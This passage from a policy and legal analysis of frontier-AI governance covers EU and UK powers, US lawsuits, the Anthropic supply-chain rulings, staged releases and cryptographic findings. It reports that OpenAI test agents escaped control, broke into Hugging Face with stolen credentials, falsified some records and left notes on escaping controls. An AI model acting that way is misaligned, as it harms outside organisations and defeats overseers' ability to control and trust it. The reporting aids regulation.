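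According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official gave reporters a different interpretation, in which the act does not apply during tests but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The most useful duties are those that would prevent an escape, such as assessing the risk and securing the test environment. Under this interpretation, a developer could not breach those duties before an escape, because the act would not yet apply.

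The text of Article 55 may help the Commission more. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have such models on the European market. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, an argument that seems to rest on this duty. The companies could answer that the duty covers only the development of models they go on to release.

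Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that judging each incident separately does not give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain soon how it interprets the act, and Parliament and the member states to amend it if the exemption turns out to be too broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent. His argument is a good reason to have a clear rule, but it does not prove that the current text contains one.

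Timing could cause a separate dispute, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission can avoid some of this dispute by focusing on what the companies have done since August.

### Britain's powers without an AI statute

British ministers have no general power to stop the release of an AI model. They and the regulators have several narrower powers, each of which depends on a particular fact:

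- The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data if it has broken data protection law. The company can appeal to a tribunal.
- Ofcom can fine online services and ask a court to block them if they fail in their duties over illegal content or the protection of children. A chatbot does not automatically fall under these rules.
- Ministers can block or unwind the takeover of an AI company on national security grounds. Someone has to be acquiring the company or its assets, so a new model release does not count.
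- Ministers can require a licence to send certain technology out of Britain. This could affect a British developer, but not an American one that serves British customers from American computers.

In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It allows temporary regulations on almost any subject if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and if existing law is not enough or would take too long to use. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to the supply of money or energy, to communications and to health services. Ministers would have to establish something close to "this system is dangerous", but the emergency must also be happening or about to happen, so a worrying test result would probably not be enough.

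The act has unusually strong safeguards for such a broad power. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if approved. Ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. If they used it against a foreign developer, they would have trouble enforcing the regulations, though they could order British internet providers and businesses to cut off the service.

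In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. Britain has one of the best-funded government testing bodies in the world, but until Parliament passes an AI law, it will have few ways to act on that body's findings without the developer's agreement.

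### Speed, evidence and protection against arbitrary use

The table compares the main powers that could take a model away from users.

| | What officials must establish | Who decides | How fast | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | Unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in listed countries | Commerce Department | Within hours | Licence application, probably refused; narrow court review |
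| EU restriction or recall | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | At least ten working days, or sooner if urgent | Hearing, then EU courts |
| British emergency regulations | Actual or imminent emergency, and urgent need | Ministers | Within hours | Vote in Parliament within days, then courts |
| British data protection order | Breach of data protection law | Data protection regulator | Usually weeks or months | Tribunal |

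American officials can act faster than the Commission normally can, and they need to publish less evidence. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals, two weeks of hearings would be far too slow. The EU's exception for urgent cases would in principle let the Commission act sooner, but the Commission has never used it against an AI model, so nobody knows how quickly it could act.

The American power is also the easiest to misuse. The R Street Institute objects that Commerce published no criteria, gave no notice and left similar models alone. Any future administration could do the same to a company it dislikes. Hegseth gave critics more reason to worry in June, when he said the order proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His remark does not show that Commerce acted out of spite, but a company that suspects a political motive has little chance of proving it in court.

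Supporters of the American approach can say that officials sometimes have intelligence they cannot show to a company. That is a reason to let a judge or a cleared outside expert see the evidence in private, which need not delay an urgent order. Congress could also make such orders expire after, say, 14 days unless officials gave written reasons. Britain's emergency law already combines a fast power with a short time limit.

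The EU protects companies much better, since they learn the grounds for a restriction and can respond to them. Diplomatic concerns unrelated to the evidence may still make the Commission hesitate to use its strongest powers. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington.

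European and British users also depend on decisions made in the United States. Neither the Commission nor the British government had any legal power to restore their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

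## Investigators, prosecutors and courts

Investigators and courts mostly examine past conduct to decide whether a person or company broke the law, which is a separate question from how dangerous an AI system is. A company could break consumer law by falsely claiming that doctors had checked a harmless fitness chatbot. If a court one day clears OpenAI of blame for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, the ruling will not make the agents any less dangerous.

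### Standards of proof

How much evidence officials need depends on what they want to do with it.

| Standard | What it means | What a technical report must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds to investigate | A plausible reason to look into something within the official's powers | A credible account of an incident, even an incomplete one |
| Balance of probabilities (in America, "preponderance of the evidence") | More likely than not | Evidence about this defendant that survives questions from the other side's experts |
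| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about any part of the offence | Evidence that rules out other reasonable explanations, including for what people knew and intended |

Investigators can get a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, if they have grounds to investigate. American courts let agencies issue one on suspicion alone, or even to check that nobody is breaking the law. Most civil cases require proof on the balance of probabilities, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

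In the earlier testing example, one positive result meant a 30 percent chance that a model had a serious flaw, and a second, independent positive result raised the chance to 77 percent. The first figure is ample reason to investigate, but even the second, though more likely than not, is far too low to send anyone to prison. Courts rarely reason from such numbers alone. They want evidence about the particular model and event, not only about how often models of that kind have the flaw.

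METR's assessment of the break-in would easily justify an investigation. In a civil trial, lawyers would ask METR's researchers why they had not checked their labels for the agents' motives more closely and had let one of the models involved read most of the transcripts. Federal judges must exclude expert evidence that does not rest on reliable methods, and California judges apply a similar check. In a criminal trial, the defence would point out that agents had falsified some of the records. Prosecutors would also need to prove what OpenAI's staff knew, which METR mostly did not examine.

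### Official reactions to the break-in

Hugging Face had reportedly called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about its agents. The FBI had published no findings by early December 2026.

In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand covered any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A preservation demand does not accuse anyone of an offence, but companies routinely delete old logs, and a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit.

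The same group asked OpenAI to halt its internal hacking tests at once, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026). A letter cannot compel OpenAI to stop. A long halt would also have kept OpenAI from learning how well its models can hack, so a demand for better isolation during the tests would have been easier to defend.

On 24 August Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. Attorney General Steve Marshall's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which is a strong conclusion to announce at the start of an investigation. OpenAI said it would give its technical report to the authorities and publish it.

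Marshall is investigating under Alabama's consumer protection law, which raises the question of how an internal test affected consumers. The agents escaped from a test, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, as if the company had put it on sale. A state could still argue that OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it works, but it would need evidence of what the company told them.

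Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley asked the company to provide internal communications, technical details and the reasons for its decisions by 1 October. He also accused it of giving its outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A congressional inquiry cannot find anyone liable, but it can lead to a new law. Hawley asked in his letter who is liable "when AI goes rogue", a question that existing law only partly answers.

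The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has also made an inquiry. As of early December, it had not announced a case over the break-in.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's own emergency office had decided that the break-in fell outside SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, so Bonta relied on older and more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims:

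- OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems.
- Its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

In his statement, Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that are known so far. The complaint alleges that OpenAI itself told his office about more than 80 occasions during testing when agents escaped its control. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks, but they include an occasion in June when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

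The claim about misleading statements may be the easiest to prove, because California could compare what OpenAI said with what it did and would not have to show how dangerous the models are. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. California needs to prove only that the statements were likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI intended to do so.

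The nuisance claim depends more on technical evidence. Californian courts have accepted such a claim against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous, but an Orange County judge rejected one against opioid makers in 2021. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed only a few organisations. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society. A court would therefore have to judge how likely a worse incident is, which nobody can yet estimate well.

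The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The record favours California on this point. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission in May and had taken over its package service by 5 July, yet the company resumed its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI can reply that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS the incident felt "very weird and unprecedented". But American courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

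OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies' incidents are no defence to a claim of deception, but they could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. A court can still find that a whole industry is careless.

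The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so 80 violations by each would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting its misleading communications about pelvic mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

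Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. Such an order could matter more than the money, because a judge would be setting safety rules for a frontier developer, a job that Congress has not given to any agency. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

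### Criminal intent when an agent acts alone

Federal prosecutors had announced no charges over the break-in by early December. They often investigate in secret, so this does not show that they have decided against charges. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, but it concerns a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

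The main federal statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. One of its offences is to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. To convict someone of this over the break-in, prosecutors would have to prove four things:

1. Somebody accessed Hugging Face's computers and obtained information.
2. They had no authorisation.
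3. The law treats a particular person or company as having done it.
4. That person or company acted intentionally.

The first two are easy, because the agents used stolen credentials and downloaded private code. The third is harder because an AI agent is not legally a person, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or someone who works there.

The fourth is the main obstacle. OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack programs that were part of the test, which the company was entitled to do. There is no public evidence that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to. Carelessness is not enough, and even the statute's separate offence of recklessly causing damage requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally. Proof that OpenAI should have acted on its early alerts would therefore help California much more than it would help a federal prosecutor.

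The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers, far more than he had expected. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. A programmer can therefore be guilty even if the software does more harm than planned, although Morris did intend his program to enter other people's computers.

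Prosecutors could try to show wilful blindness. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing something if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. Prosecutors would have to show that when staff resumed testing on 7 July, they believed agents would very probably break into outside computers. OpenAI says its incident leaders had not grasped how significant the agents' communication was. Internal messages could support or contradict this, which is one reason Hawley's request for them matters.

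A bolder theory would treat the agents' reasoning as OpenAI's own intent. Some agents carried on attacking Hugging Face after producing reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. But the law treats software as a tool, not an employee, so a court would have to accept that software can have a guilty mind. Even a human employee who hacked another company to cheat on an internal test would not obviously be acting for the employer's benefit.

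Intent is much easier to prove when a person gives the instruction. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank is as guilty as if they had typed the commands themselves. A sales manager who tells an agent to get a rival's price list "by any means" is a harder case. If the agent hacks the rival, a jury might infer that the manager intended it to, especially if the same agent had done it before.

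Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 does not change this. The section, as published in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to illegally access or damage a computer. It cites the computer-crime statute and the laws on identity documents and wire fraud. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first, but only Congress can change what counts as a federal crime. The order also mentions using AI agents to obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose, which describes a fraudster much better than a developer whose test went wrong.

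British law leads to a similar result. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

Legislatures could create an offence of recklessly running a dangerous agent. A human hacker can go to prison, and the offence would let prosecutors also charge a company whose agents do the same thing without instructions. But it might make companies less willing to test their models or report what happens. Civil lawsuits already give developers a reason to be careful, and they can lead to better safeguards without proof of a guilty mind. A new offence would be easier to justify for a developer that ignored repeated warnings than for one whose first precautions failed.

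### How courts review officials' technical judgements

When officials restrict a product, the company can often ask a court to overturn the decision. Judges normally ask whether the officials had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and reasoned sensibly from the evidence, rather than deciding for themselves whether the product is dangerous. American courts developed much of this law in cases about pollution and nuclear waste.

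In *Ethyl v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency act if emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies said this required proof of actual harm. Such proof was hard to find because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order by five votes to four. It held that endangering people means putting them at risk, and that a severe harm can justify action at a lower probability than a mild one. The agency could rely on incomplete evidence if it explained how it reached its conclusion.

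The Supreme Court was stricter in the *Benzene* case (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, assuming that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is safe. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the agency first had to show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes may well be. The agency did not have to calculate the risk precisely, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. In 1987 it set the same limit again, this time with estimates of the risk.

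These decisions differ partly because the statutes do. Suppose testers report that they cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. That report might support a restriction under a law like the one in *Ethyl*, if officials explained why the possible harm was so serious. It would not be enough under a law like the one in *Benzene*, because failing to rule out a risk does not show that the risk is significant.

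In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, a prediction that nobody could test. The court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". It also noted that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty. This deference seems to suit predictions about frontier AI models well, provided that the officials who make them have the expertise and admit what they do not know.

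In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court reduced officials' freedom in a different way. It ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but still defer to agencies on technical facts. If Congress let officials restrict models that pose a "serious cyber risk", a judge would decide what those words mean, and officials would have more latitude to decide whether a model's test results met that definition.

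An agency must usually defend its decision with the reasons it had at the time, not better ones its lawyers find later. A secret or hurried assessment can therefore make even a sensible decision hard to defend in court. However, export controls, such as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are largely not subject to this kind of review.

EU judges also defer to officials on complex science, but they expect officials to base their decisions on some scientific evidence. In *Pfizer* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court ruled that institutions may act before a danger is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

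### The "supply-chain risk" cases

In 2026, two American courts applied these ideas to the Department of War's claim that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and reached opposite results.

The dispute began over a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

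| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The department won on 25 September |

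#### The ruling in California

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found almost no technical support for the designation. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, gave the government's whole explanation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, but he did not explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Department of War has installed it. The department and its contractors also test each new model before use.

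The government then stopped relying on its argument about interference during an operation and said instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only remaining difference was that the government did not trust the company.

The government asked for the greatest deference, in words very close to those in *Baltimore Gas*, because it was making predictions within its expertise. Judge Rita Lin replied that the designation could not stand even with that deference, since officials had no reason to suspect covert sabotage. Congress did not mean the acts of an adversary to include openly insisting on a contract term.

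The timing and authorship of the memo also counted against the government. Michael dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post and was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He was therefore deeply involved in the dispute and knew which answer Hegseth wanted. On 4 March he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which was odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

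Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She set aside the designation and approved a permanent injunction. The government may still choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side in the other case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that this gives too little weight to military needs. He objects that the armed forces cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker one for labeling Anthropic a security threat. However, the department also worried that Claude could reach its systems through contractors.

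#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The central question was what "manipulate" means. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive and held that Anthropic had manipulated the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks.

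On this reading, the department needed very little technical evidence. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for its concerns, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work as expected. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

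At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of Claude's competitors. Every major developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading of "manipulate", officials could use the statute against almost any of them.

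Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the majority's view, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

The different statutes explain much of the disagreement between the two courts, but the courts also differed on why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he acted because the company rejected a contract term. Lin's account is more convincing on the evidence in her order, since Michael himself wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "hostile" conduct in the press increased the risk. The majority's account explains why the dispute began, but not why rejecting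 a term justified going so far beyond ending the contract.

The war with Iran, which began days after the dispute peaked, also influenced the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. This kind of deference is based on the harm a judge's mistake could do in wartime rather than on the quality of the department's technical evidence.

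#### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's claim is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any AI supplier.

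Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks one is likely here because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. No decision on the request had become public by early December.

Until the court decides, both rulings apply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. They may have to find, report and remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department, although the California injunction blocks Hegseth's wider ban on doing any business with the company.

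## The range of responses open to an executive

A president or prime minister, the ministers and the agencies under them usually have to respond to a dangerous AI system before any court considers it. They have at least seven options, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Watch. Officials keep testing the model and collecting reports, but ask nobody to change anything.
2. Ask for a fix. The developer repairs a flaw while the model stays available, as OpenAI did after CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent.
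3. Delay or stage the release. The developer holds the model back for a while, or gives it to a few customers first.
4. Harden what the model could attack. Banks, hospitals and software companies strengthen their own systems.
5. Restrict users. The developer keeps some people away from the model, or from some of its abilities. In September OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).
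6. Withdraw the model. Anthropic had to do this with Fable 5 in June.
7. Stop development. The developer stops training the model, or stops its own staff from using it.

Hardening fits awkwardly in this order, because it takes nothing away from the developer but can cost everyone else a great deal.

Companies sometimes choose one of the stronger responses themselves. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks and limit its use by staff (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also suggested a law, which does not yet exist, that would let CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, decide when a pause in training is warranted.

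### Comparing the responses

| | Speed | Reversibility | Main cost | If another developer has the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Immediate | Complete | Harm that happens in the meantime | Works if officials watch both |
| Ask for a fix | A day to several weeks | Easy | Engineers' time and more blocked requests | Protects only the repaired model |
| Delay or stage | Days, but only before release | Easy | Users and defenders wait | Little use once the other model is out |
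| Harden | Months to years | Hard, but there is rarely a reason to reverse it | New software and equipment for everyone at risk | Still works |
| Restrict users | Hours to days | Easy | Excluded users lose a tool | Attackers can switch |
| Withdraw | Hours, if the model runs on the developer's servers | Easy, though customers may not return | All users lose a tool | Attackers can switch |
| Stop development | Quick to order, slow to verify | Training can resume, but the developer has lost time | Lost research and revenue | Fails unless the other developer stops too |

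A delay helps most when defenders use the time to harden their systems. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If that is right, a delay of a few weeks could help a bank that is already repairing its software, but not a water company that hasn't started.

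Withdrawing a model from public use has no effect if the model was never released. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so only better isolation or limits on OpenAI's own use of the model could have prevented the attack.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model to a short list of trusted partners first. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

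Two days later, OpenAI began a limited preview of its flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so it is hard to see what holding Terra back achieved.

It is not entirely clear who approved the customers. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but in its announcement OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed government clearance. OpenAI therefore seems to have proposed customers whom officials could reject. It did not publicly name the partners.

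The public also had to rely on OpenAI for the technical case, because officials told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. On one set of hacking tasks, Sol was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the level of hacking ability that calls for the company's strictest precautions.

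OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that this would keep the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. The argument about security teams is a good one because OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. But OpenAI also used the preview to continue testing and to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

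The company expected to add customers the following week and to release the models generally "in the coming weeks". By 1 September it was already announcing plans to release its next flagship, Astra, broadly.

The staged release may have worked better than most restrictions on a single model. While Fable 5 was offline and Mythos was limited to partners, attackers had no obvious American alternative of similar strength. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, five days after the preview began, but its safeguards were meant to block most help with hacking.

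### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of these problems, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms or give the methods or exact dates of discovery. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

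Five days earlier, Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, and some news coverage confused the two findings. The earlier work is unrelated and describes an attack that nobody could carry out in practice. Anthropic had also published weaknesses in July, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that they did not affect any system in use. The December finding does concern algorithms in use, so there is a much better reason to keep it secret.

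On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The public cannot check this, but two companies found weaknesses separately and a foreign government agency vouched for the discovery. That is stronger support than the White House had when it acted on Amazon's jailbreak.

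#### The call to upgrade

On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency asked them, among other things, to inventory the cryptography each system uses and plan to replace hardware where necessary. Operators should isolate and monitor anything they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

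The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but on the same day it joined two other offices in saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam said that the two statements address different questions. Spies already copy encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so an attack far in the future can be a reason to upgrade encryption now.

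A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca makes this more precise. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, switching to new cryptography takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old kind in z years. Some of the data is at risk if

x + y > z

If medical records must stay secret for 15 years and a hospital needs four years to switch, the hospital has a problem unless the attack is at least 19 years away, because upgrading cannot protect records that somebody has already copied.

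Hardening suits this case because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so withdrawing the models that found them would leave every affected system vulnerable. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, so secrecy would probably only delay further discoveries.

#### The request to limit research

The NSA also tried to stop development in one narrow area. It asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, citing the Financial Times, describes a milder request to leave such work to small, tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency.

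The companies seem to have continued testing, but they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is closer to the milder request. In their statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is strong against a full stop, which would also keep defenders from learning about the next weakness, but weaker against using small teams, since every extra person who knows a method could leak it.

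#### How fast to move

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the deadline for completing the US federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Britain's targets are 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everything else.

The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the 2031 date "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Whitehouse thinks the timetable is sufficient but will keep it under review. He notes that 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. AI companies can upgrade faster than a water company whose equipment is meant to last for decades. But Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, so their hurry gives ministers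 good reason to explain why 2031 is still soon enough.

### Who advises and who decides

#### The White House

No single American body decides what to do about a dangerous model. In June the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. The president can overrule any of them within the law.

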